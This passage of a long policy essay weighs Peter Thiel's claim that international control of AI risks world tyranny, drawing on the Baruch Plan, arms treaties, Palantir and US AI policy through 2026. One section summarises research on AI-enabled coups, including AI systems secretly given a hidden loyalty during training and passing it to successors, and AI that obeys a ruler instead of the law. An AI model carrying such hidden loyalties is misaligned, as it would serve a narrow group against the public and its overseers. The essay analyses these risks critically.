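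The best known of them, Albert Einstein, proposed in an October 1945 article (online at Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive) that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hand all their military strength to a world government. It would also have the power to intervene in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority. "Do I fear tyranny of a World Government? Of course I do," he wrote, but he feared another war more. He even thought the menace of atomic energy might be a good thing, because it could frighten people into bringing order to international affairs, which they would not do "without the pressure of fear".

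Einstein's views on world government strongly support Thiel's argument. He at first wanted the smaller nations to be free to stay out, but by 1947 he wanted no member to be able to leave, and he accepted that this carried a risk of civil war (quoted in The Dish, *Einstein Writes*, 2008). Bertrand Russell had gone further in August 1945, when he hoped in *The Bomb and Civilization* that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

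The idea was popular in the United States too. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* reports a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52% of Americans favoured the country joining in abolishing national armed forces and having an international police force keep the peace, while 24% were opposed. Five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters by 1949. Connecticut voters backed its position in a referendum by more than eleven to one. Twenty-two senators and over 100 representatives sponsored a resolution to make a world federation the goal of American foreign policy.

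Within a few years, the movement had almost disappeared from politics. Yoder blames McCarthy-era anti-communist hysteria and also the federalists themselves, who answered charges of disloyalty when they began supporting the United Nations as a tool against Moscow. The organisation's first president, Cord Meyer, left to join the CIA.

This history supports Thiel's claim that fear of catastrophe makes people want a single power over the world. It also shows that another fear can easily outweigh that one, since Americans who feared the Soviet Union did not want to share a government with it.

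### The Baruch Plan

Governments meanwhile discussed the narrower idea of international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these negotiations for lessons about AI. A group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the most detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries would keep their power stations and peaceful research.

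The consultants also deliberately preserved some rivalry between countries in case the authority broke down. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would end up with all of them.

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version of the consultants' plan. The consultants had left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history on the US Department of Energy's OSTI website. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which could include atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block it. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end, so they could abandon it partway without losing much.

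Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without Soviet agreement, the plan never took effect.

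Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan talks failed for so many reasons that no single one was decisive. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. *Time* complained that Baruch treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

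The arms race followed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, France and China had all done so by 1964. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Thiel can point out that the world rejected a universal authority and has survived so far. His opponents can answer that it survived partly by luck, which he more or less concedes about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

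The failure counts against the idea that such plans lead easily to a world state, because neither great power would accept an authority it did not control. That reluctance guards against tyranny, but it also blocks useful treaties. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, regrets that countries resist giving up sovereignty "even when doing so would be in humanity's best interest" and wants to make giving it up easier. Caplan would see the resistance as a safeguard. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from the comparison, mentions a 2024 paper on AI that explicitly revives the Acheson-Lilienthal approach.

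### Treaties that governments did accept

Governments later agreed to weaker controls on several dangerous technologies.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1975 | 1989 |
| Subject | Spread of nuclear weapons | Germ weapons | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| Inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None | None; governments report their own figures |
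| Money | Roughly €400 million a year for the IAEA, over a third of it for inspection | A few million dollars a year at most | Hundreds of millions of dollars every three years, mostly aid to poorer countries |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | One year's notice, after an initial four years |
| Known breach | North Korea's weapons programme | A huge secret Soviet programme | Illegal production in eastern China in the 2010s |

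None of these treaties created a police force or an army. The IAEA, the most powerful of the organisations involved, is small. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which means about 38 were in the field worldwide on an average day.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers have grown, but only with the consent of each country. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and governments drew up an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 countries with the protocol in force and 47 with inspection agreements but no protocol. Under the standard agreement, inspectors must also concentrate on material that could readily be made into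 a bomb and keep other checks to a minimum. When the agency recently revised its inspection plans for 45 countries, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

Countries can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. In November 2026, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Iran over whether to leave. Ten days later, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had said parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided.

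Iran also shows that a right to leave may not be worth much. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That November the head of the IAEA told his board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but that full inspections had not resumed. The agency insisted that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, but it had no force to make Iran comply. The force used against Iran came from powerful states that already had it, so someone worried about tyranny probably has more reason to watch those states than the inspectors.

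The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite weakness. It is too weak to threaten anyone's freedom or to offer much safety. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people to make germ weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

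The Montreal Protocol is a better model for people who want to ban a technology everywhere. Every country has joined it, partly because members restrict trade in the banned chemicals with outsiders and pay poorer countries to switch. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making a banned gas again. They traced much of it to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down without having to search private homes, and emissions fell.

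Even so, members of the Montreal Protocol have expanded it. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for countries that voted against the change. In 2016 governments added a group of gases that warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Thiel could fairly call this mission creep, though after more than thirty years the treaty still covers only certain chemicals.

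The European Union supports Thiel's argument better. In 1951 six countries placed their coal and steel industries, which supplied the materials of war, under a common authority. That body grew into a union with a parliament, a court and, for most members, a single currency. In 2008 Caplan thought Western and Central Europe had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government. So a body with authority over a few materials can become something like a state. But its members ratified each major step, it did not become a tyranny, and Britain left in 2020. Over the same period the world as a whole moved away from unity, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193.

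### Where AI differs

AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which matters to Thiel's argument because the harder the problem, the stronger the case for giving a regulator more power. A nuclear bomb needs rare material, and advances in physics don't reduce the amount much. AI chips, however, are ordinary commercial goods, and a company can use the same ones to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private firms lead the field, that much of the knowledge is public, and that the risks are less obvious than the destruction of a city. They also note that once a country can reliably retaliate against an attack, more bombs give it little advantage. AI has no such obvious limit, so the temptation to cheat could keep growing.

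Researchers have nonetheless proposed ways to check compliance without watching everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate large stocks of chips, verify that a known data centre is not running a big training job, and confirm that safety test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. These include accounting for how a data centre has used its computing power and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. Most of these methods involve inspecting machines, and protecting whistleblowers would give citizens more power against the state.

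The right to withdraw would be a harder problem. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country with a large stock of chips could start a forbidden training run on or before the day it left an AI treaty. Negotiators who took that danger seriously would be tempted to forbid withdrawal, as Einstein did in his proposal for a world government. That would remove one of the main differences between a treaty and a world state.

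### A worked comparison

If we set the prophecy aside, international control is worse than no control only if it increases the expected harm from lasting tyranny by more than it reduces the expected harm from catastrophe. The expected harm from each is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, international control reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of a lasting tyranny from 1% to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, control is worth having, because it lowers the first risk by four percentage points and raises the second by only one. The other rows of the table change one or more of these figures.

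| Invented case | Cut in catastrophe risk | Added risk of tyranny | Badness of tyranny (catastrophe = 1) | Harm removed and added | Control is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4 points | 1 point | 1 | 4 and 1 | Better |
| Important countries cheat | 0.5 points | 1 point | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | Worse |
| Control requires watching everyone | 4 points | 6 points | 1 | 4 and 6 | Worse |
| Tyranny is much worse than catastrophe | 4 points | 1 point | 5 | 4 and 5 | Worse |
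| Catastrophe is very likely without control | 50 points | 6 points | 5 | 50 and 30 | Better |

The risk of a permanent world state can more easily outweigh the case for an AI treaty when the risk of catastrophe from AI is modest than when it is very high. Yudkowsky, who expects almost certain disaster, can therefore accept a treaty that would alarm someone who thinks the risk is 10%.

Thiel and the safety advocates disagree most about how much international control would change the risks of catastrophe and tyranny. Thiel thinks control would greatly increase the risk of tyranny. In the scenario he imagines, where the AI "still goes mad" under a world state, control does almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so any added risk of tyranny is too much. The advocates expect control to greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they think a treaty among independent states would add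 little risk of tyranny. The two sides disagree less about how bad the outcomes would be, since both fear permanent tyranny. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, which is a reason to take the fourth row seriously.

Caplan's guesses help to show what Thiel would have to prove. Suppose a world state had a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad. A treaty that cut the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points would then have to raise the chance of a world state by about 16 points to cancel the benefit. A treaty that nobody could leave, with its own armed force, might do that, but one like the Montreal Protocol surely would not.

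The comparison leaves out the medicines and other benefits that people would lose if control slowed useful research. Counting those losses would strengthen Thiel's case. The comparison also assumes that uncontrolled AI would not help a tyrant gain power, and his case is weaker if that assumption is false.

### What would settle the point

Evidence could improve some of these estimates. Governments could run trials in which one team hides a data centre and a team from a rival country tries to find it using only chip records, electricity use and satellite pictures. If the searchers nearly always succeeded, a treaty would not need general surveillance. Researchers could also track how many chips it takes to reach a given level of AI ability. If that number kept falling quickly, Thiel's claim that only a universal power could stop dangerous AI would become much stronger.

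The text of a treaty would be evidence too. Its authors could keep it far from a world state by:

- letting inspectors enter chip factories and large data centres but not homes or small offices;
- leaving arrests to national police and courts;
- requiring members to renew the agreement every few years;
- spreading any shared facilities among rival countries, as Oppenheimer's group proposed.

Thiel has not said whether he would accept a treaty with these limits. The safety advocates have not shown that it would be strong enough, especially if a member could leave and start training the next day. Requiring departing members to first shut down their largest data centres under inspection might help, but a government that wanted to cheat could refuse, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

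## Does regulation or technology give a tyrant more power?

A frightened public might let a world ruler take office, but he would still need the power to find and stop people who disobeyed him. Thiel expects him to get that power mainly from laws and treaties. Several critics think he would get it from technology companies, including Thiel's own.

### Douthat's question

Ross Douthat put this objection to Thiel in an interview that *The New York Times* published on 26 June 2025. He listed Thiel's investments in AI, weapons and surveillance, and said that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order "would maybe be using the tools that you are building". He imagined a ruler who banned further progress but gladly kept what Palantir had already made. The Nerd Reich, whose author thinks Douthat let Thiel off too easily, reprints the exchange.

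Douthat's version is more plausible than one in which the ruler simply hates machines. A ruler who stopped invention at the right moment would keep his surveillance systems and prevent anyone from inventing a way around them, whereas one who destroyed every computer would have trouble governing the world.

Thiel replied that there were many scenarios and that he obviously didn't think this was what he was doing. Douthat said he didn't think so either, and asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel addressed that question in a passage quoted by Matthew d'Ancona in The New World, a British weekly, saying that the rest of the world already defers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines and to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on power stations.

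These examples show how people come to obey, but not what a ruler would use against those who refuse. Governments can also break the habit they describe. For example, many countries gave their citizens AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, which the FDA never authorised, and Russia and China license their own reactors.

Another exchange in the interview attracted more attention. Douthat said that many people in AI hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and asked whether Thiel considered this fantasy, hype or something to worry about. He then said he assumed Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said he didn't know and that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems". According to *The Billionaires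 Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), he then talked about conquering death through technology and about the Christian hope of eternal life.

Comment's *Awake O Sleeper*, an editorial in a Christian magazine, calls Thiel's hesitation "the pause heard round the world" and ends its quotation at the "But" that followed his yes. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* treats the hesitation as a sign that he wants a new species to take over. His words fit a milder reading at least as well, because someone who hopes people will live for centuries in altered bodies might wonder whether that counts as the human race enduring. The exchange also suggests that Thiel would lose more than money if research stopped, because he hopes for a cure for death.

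### What Palantir sells

Palantir's software connects records that a customer already holds in separate systems, so that an analyst can search police reports, visa files and phone data together. The company mostly does not collect information itself. Guerra (2026) writes in *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist* that major security and intelligence agencies around the world have used Gotham, a Palantir product, for years. Michaelson calls Palantir the largest supplier of surveillance technology to the state, and says that officials have recently used its software to find and arrest people suspected of being in the United States illegally.

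The company responds that its customers control their own data and that its software records who viewed which data. Those records are a safeguard if someone independent reviews them, but they would not constrain a ruler who appointed the reviewers.

Connecting records is one of the steps that most worry people who study how governments misuse AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, followed six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to the safeguards and later changes. The systems were number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, the Dutch system SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera.

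They had expected the features that help authoritarian rule to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. Instead they found the same features under both, in different combinations:

- officials gather administrative records in one place and use them for policing or political punishment;
- the law leaves gaps, so misuse goes unpunished;
- the people who are supposed to check the machine's output don't do so properly;
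- the system encodes traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

The second feature counts against Thiel because it means that too little regulation can help an authoritarian government. But the study also gives him some support, since all six systems serve police forces, armies or other public bodies. Six cases, chosen partly because enough had been published about them in English, cannot show how common any of this is. They also concern authoritarian practices within countries rather than a world state.

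### Rulers who need fewer people

The more serious argument is that AI might make a tyrant less dependent on people's obedience. Even the worst dictators have needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse orders. In December 2024 the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Several commanders refused orders, and the legislators voted the decree down within hours. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites this in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* as a case in which disobedience probably prevented something much worse.

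If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and clerks and did whatever the ruler told them, nobody would be left to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about dictators and adds that automated armies could make military coups more likely. It also mentions that an enemy could take control of an automated force by hacking it, a danger that is smaller with human armies.

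Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the main study of such coups for Forethought in April 2025. They identified three conditions that would help a small group seize power:

1. Developers build AI systems that are loyal to a leader and not to the law.
2. Someone gives the systems a hidden loyalty during training. If those systems then help to build their successors, they could pass it on.
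3. A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could exploit these conditions. In a later overview, *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar points out that power is already very unequal but still widely distributed, and that surveillance and persuasion technology could help a small group keep whatever power it seized.

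AI might also help a tyranny last longer. Caplan thought that totalitarian regimes softened when their officials lost faith. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI systems could avoid that problem, provided the systems kept obeying him.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime cannot frighten or jail an AI agent as it can a disloyal official, and the agent's loyalty would be nothing like a person's. If AI also takes over much of people's work, the ruler will face many unemployed, aggrieved citizens.

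A dictator gains most if engineers learn to make AI reliably obedient. If they don't, he runs the same risk of losing control of it as everyone else. Progress on AI safety therefore does not remove the danger of tyranny and could make it worse. This is partly why Forethought considers government misuse of AI about as important as AI that pursues goals of its own.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so these are forecasts, but armies have begun using the technology. Forethought mentions reports that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude in its raid on the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran. The human soldiers and officers involved could still have refused.

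### Safeguards that limit governments

Most of the proposed safeguards are regulations, but many limit the government's own power. Forethought points out that in the United States only a Defense Department directive specifically governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could withdraw it at any time. Forethought wants legislators to consider limits on how much autonomous force one person may command, and weapons that work only when several people authorise them. It also favours AI that follows the law even when an official tells it not to.

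The table compares some of these proposals with other measures, according to who would lose power and who would gain it.

| Measure | Who loses power | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must authorise autonomous weapons | Any single commander or leader | The others who must agree |
| Agencies may not get around privacy law by buying personal data from brokers | Police and intelligence agencies | Citizens and courts |
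| Officials must log their use of AI, and auditors may inspect the logs | The executive | The legislature and its auditors |
| Citizens get better privacy tools | The state | Citizens, including some criminals |
| Government gets new AI models before others | Everyone else | The executive |
| A treaty caps the training of new models | AI developers | Governments and their inspectors |

The fourth measure is not a regulation, and the last two could worry someone who fears concentrated power. Whether regulation helps a tyrant therefore depends a good deal on whom it restricts. Thiel's warning applies best to rules that give a government or an international body unchecked authority over a technology.

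Some of the safeguards could also be international. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their armed forces. Soldiers who can refuse an order make a disastrous attack less likely, whichever side they are on, so a country could have reason to want this even though it normally benefits when its enemy's army works badly. Such a treaty would make rulers more dependent on their own people, which is nearly the opposite of what Thiel expects a treaty to do. The treaty would be hard to verify, since a government could put an officer beside a machine and order him always to agree with it.

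Amodei wants legal limits too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises the tools he says an autocrat could use: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist that he compares to Bismarck. He thinks governments should never use mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, and proposes new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He would allow democracies to use the same tools against autocratic enemies. That exception is risky because a government that owns such a system could later use it against its own population.

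Amodei's company, Anthropic, has already tried to set limits by contract. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A private company evidently has trouble restraining a government that wants its product, which is a reason to put the limits in law.

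### Where Thiel has a point

Laws can also expand surveillance. The laws on terrorism and money laundering that Thiel complains about gave governments much of their current ability to monitor people's payments, and no technology company could have compelled every bank to cooperate. Companies usually have to buy, collect or ask for information that a state can force people to hand over.

Rules about AI can concentrate power in the same way. Forethought notes that a recent American executive order gives parts of the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. There may be good security reasons for this, such as fixing weaknesses before attackers find them. But the order also creates a temporary version of sole access to the best AI, which is one of the three conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

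Companies can use regulation too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country with a temporary lead in AI might influence national and international rules to make its lead permanent. An expensive licence, for example, would leave fewer developers, and a ruler could more easily take over three companies than three hundred. A legislature could reduce this danger by exempting small developers as long as their systems stayed weak.

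Thiel is also right that widely shared technology can protect people from a central power. Encrypted messages make it harder for police to find protest organisers, and people who have downloaded an AI model can keep using it after the government bans it. Forethought recommends privacy tools for this reason, though it admits that plotters can hide behind them too. Thiel also claims that a society without growth becomes more violent and authoritarian. If he is right, a long halt to research would be dangerous even if no world government enforced it.

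But spreading a technology widely does not always protect freedom. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented surveillance systems can serve authoritarian ends because responsibility is divided among so many agencies and suppliers that nobody is accountable for the result. Some technologies also give a much larger advantage to whoever already has the most money and equipment. An encrypted phone keeps the police from reading a dissident's messages, but it does little to protect him if they have ten thousand armed drones.

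Much of this disagreement is about what protects people from a bad government. Thiel puts most of his trust in exit, meaning the chance to move one's home or money somewhere else. He has less faith in voters and legislatures. D'Ancona quotes his 2009 remark, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible". People who propose laws to limit governments' use of AI put their trust in courts, elected bodies and officials who can say no. Exit is more useful to a billionaire than to most people. USC Dornsife mentions reports that Thiel secured a 477-acre property in New Zealand as a refuge. For someone who cannot afford to emigrate, a court order against an unlawful search is probably better protection.

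### The charge of self-interest

Critics have often accused Thiel of dressing up his business interests as prophecy. He certainly has something to lose. Rules on AI or surveillance could affect several of his investments and those of his firm Founders Fund:

- Palantir could lose sales if governments restricted how their agencies combine personal records.
- Anduril, an arms company that Founders Fund backed early, makes autonomous drones and would be affected by limits on autonomous weapons.
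- OpenAI, to which Thiel pledged money at its launch in 2015 and in which Founders Fund later invested, would have to obey any cap on training.
- SpaceX, another early Founders Fund investment, also develops AI models and would face the same cap.
- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in which Thiel invested $200,000, has already suffered from regulation. The Dutch privacy authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

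Founders Fund does not publish the size of most of its stakes, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a given rule would cost Thiel.

Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of *Fortune*, makes the charge most fully in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. He calls Thiel's Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain Thiel's portfolio and finds the convenience "too perfect to ignore", though he does not conclude that Thiel is insincere. His stronger complaint is that people cannot discuss whether a particular rule is well designed once they believe its supporters are serving the Antichrist.

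Lichtenberg overstates part of the case when he says Palantir's business depends on minimal oversight. The company also sells software to Britain's National Health Service, which must follow strict rules on patient data. Palantir largely uses language models that other companies have trained, so a cap on training might hurt it less than a strong privacy law would. If Thiel had designed his theory only to protect Palantir, he would probably have warned about privacy laws instead.

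Other critics focus more on Thiel's power than on his profits. The Week's *Religion*, a digest of opinion, quotes Adrian Daub, who wrote in *The Guardian* that Thiel seems to be "desperately trying to disidentify" from the influence he already has. Michaelson offers another explanation for how Thiel can sell surveillance while warning against it: Palantir is itself a restrainer, or katechon, and to fight the Antichrist "one must become a bit like him". This reading fits Thiel's 2004 essay, in which he recommended secret cooperation among intelligence services. It also fits his warning that a restrainer can turn into the Antichrist, though he has not explained how anyone would notice in time that Palantir had done so.

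The simplest version of the charge, that Thiel invented the theology to protect the AI investments of the 2020s, is unlikely because his interest in it is much older. He took up Wolfgang Palaver's work on Schmitt and the katechon in 1996, before he founded PayPal or Palantir. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, which is hostile to him, says he has been developing his political theory of the enemy openly for at least twenty years.

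But Thiel did change the theory's targets. In 2005 he was funding Yudkowsky's institute, and twenty years later he called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist. Thiel may have changed his mind because Yudkowsky went from trying to build safe superhuman AI to trying to stop anyone from building it. The money investors could now make from AI may also have influenced him. We can't tell from the theory's age which reason mattered more.

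A person's motive for making an argument does not show that the argument is wrong. Caplan, an economist who does not own a surveillance company, made almost the same case about world government in 2008. Anyone can check, without knowing what Thiel owns, whether a treaty allows its members to leave or whether a tax database has grown beyond its original purpose. Amodei's company might likewise profit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, but this does not show that his warnings are false.

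Thiel's motives matter more when listeners have to take his word for something, such as his assurance that Palantir would never be completely in step with Washington. Outsiders can't easily check this because much of Palantir's work for intelligence agencies is secret, and Thiel benefits if people believe him. Palantir sells to the US government, though Thiel calls the United States a natural candidate for the Antichrist. IRS criminal investigators use its software to look for tax evaders, though Thiel complains that it has become hard to hide one's money.

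We could learn more about Thiel's motives from his response to a rule that limited governments but also cost Palantir money, such as a requirement to get a warrant before combining a citizen's records. His fear of a total state is a reason to support that rule, but he owns shares in Palantir and so has a financial reason to oppose it.

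## Has the argument affected AI policy?

American officials have warned that rules made in the name of AI safety could lead to tyranny, which is close to Thiel's argument without the theology. No public record shows a federal official saying that AI regulation would bring the Antichrist to power, and nobody has shown that the officials took their warning from Thiel. The Italian members of parliament in Bove's report did respond to the religious claim, and they attacked it.

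### Official warnings about safety and tyranny

Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, seven months before the San Francisco lectures, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an approving commentary from a free-market think tank. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead and would paralyse a promising technology. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. PBS reported that the United States then did not sign a statement on responsible AI that more than 60 countries signed. Britain also declined to sign.

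In VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an official American editorial, Vance says that countries need "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and don't strangle it. This suggests that he doesn't see every such regime as a step towards the Antichrist.

He had expressed a similar suspicion of safety warnings at a Senate hearing in July 2024, when he worried that the heads of large AI companies talked about terrible dangers to get rules that would protect them from competitors. In this argument, as in Thiel's, the warnings are a pretext, but they benefit companies rather than a world ruler. The hearing took place after Thiel's 2023 lecture in Paris and before his Hoover Institution interview. The two men have known each other for over a decade, so the dates don't rule out private influence in either direction.

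In May 2025, Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance doubted it, because China might not pause. He also said the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI, which is nearly the opposite of Thiel's advice to ignore the pope on moral questions.

The closest official parallel to Thiel's argument is a speech by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, nine days after the first San Francisco lecture. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the United Nations transcript, and he also rejected global governance of AI. He added that too much regulation encourages centralisation and "increases the danger that these tools will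 be used for tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

Most of the other speakers wanted more international cooperation. Panama's foreign minister asked for an international regulatory framework, and China's vice-minister wanted the UN to play the central role. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea called for common global norms, though in the same passage he used Thiel's favourite insult, saying that nobody could reverse technological progress "like the Luddites". The central control that Kratsios rejected did not yet exist. The UN General Assembly had just created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a laboratory or punish anyone.

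The United States repeated the position to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, calling efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". This was a change from March 2024, when the United States, under President Biden, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Stimson Center also notes that the American tone at the Security Council had changed.

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, linked fear to tyranny more explicitly. He complained in Delhi of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international meetings and compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned for decades. He said that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralisation and, "in the name of safety", make tyrannical control more likely. Thiel's argument also moves from fear to central power to tyranny.

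But the two men disagree about the danger. Thiel concedes that runaway AI and the other catastrophes are partly real, and his argument depends on people fearing them enough to give up their freedom. Kratsios treats the gravest risks as speculation. If he is right, governments have no reason to accept global control, and he can reject it without a theory of how a tyrant would rise. He also told the Delhi audience that regulatory frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust. Brookings points out that the United States endorsed a declaration there that refers to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, so the American objection was mainly to binding rules and new international authorities.

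### Trump's change of tone

President Trump opposed global governance long before Thiel lectured on the Antichrist. In September 2018 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected "the ideology of globalism" and would never surrender its sovereignty to an unelected global bureaucracy. *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical article in the Nonzero newsletter, treats the American position on AI as one application of this general view. But Trump can make exceptions. The day before Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to help verify compliance.

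On AI itself, his statements changed within two months in autumn 2026:

- On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported.
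- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Trump signed the accord the day after Thiel began his Nashville lectures. If Thiel had been steering the president, Trump would probably have moved away from oversight in those weeks, but he moved slightly towards it. Thiel may still have had some influence, since Trump might have gone further without him. The accord is also voluntary and national, so Thiel could accept it more easily than a treaty.

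### The fight over state laws

The main domestic dispute has been over federal preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. Supporters of preemption say companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules and still compete with China. Opponents say it would remove the only binding AI rules Americans have.

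In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Late that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

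An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House has also put pressure on its own party, telling Republican legislators in Utah in February 2026 that it opposed an AI transparency bill by one of them, Doug Fiefia.

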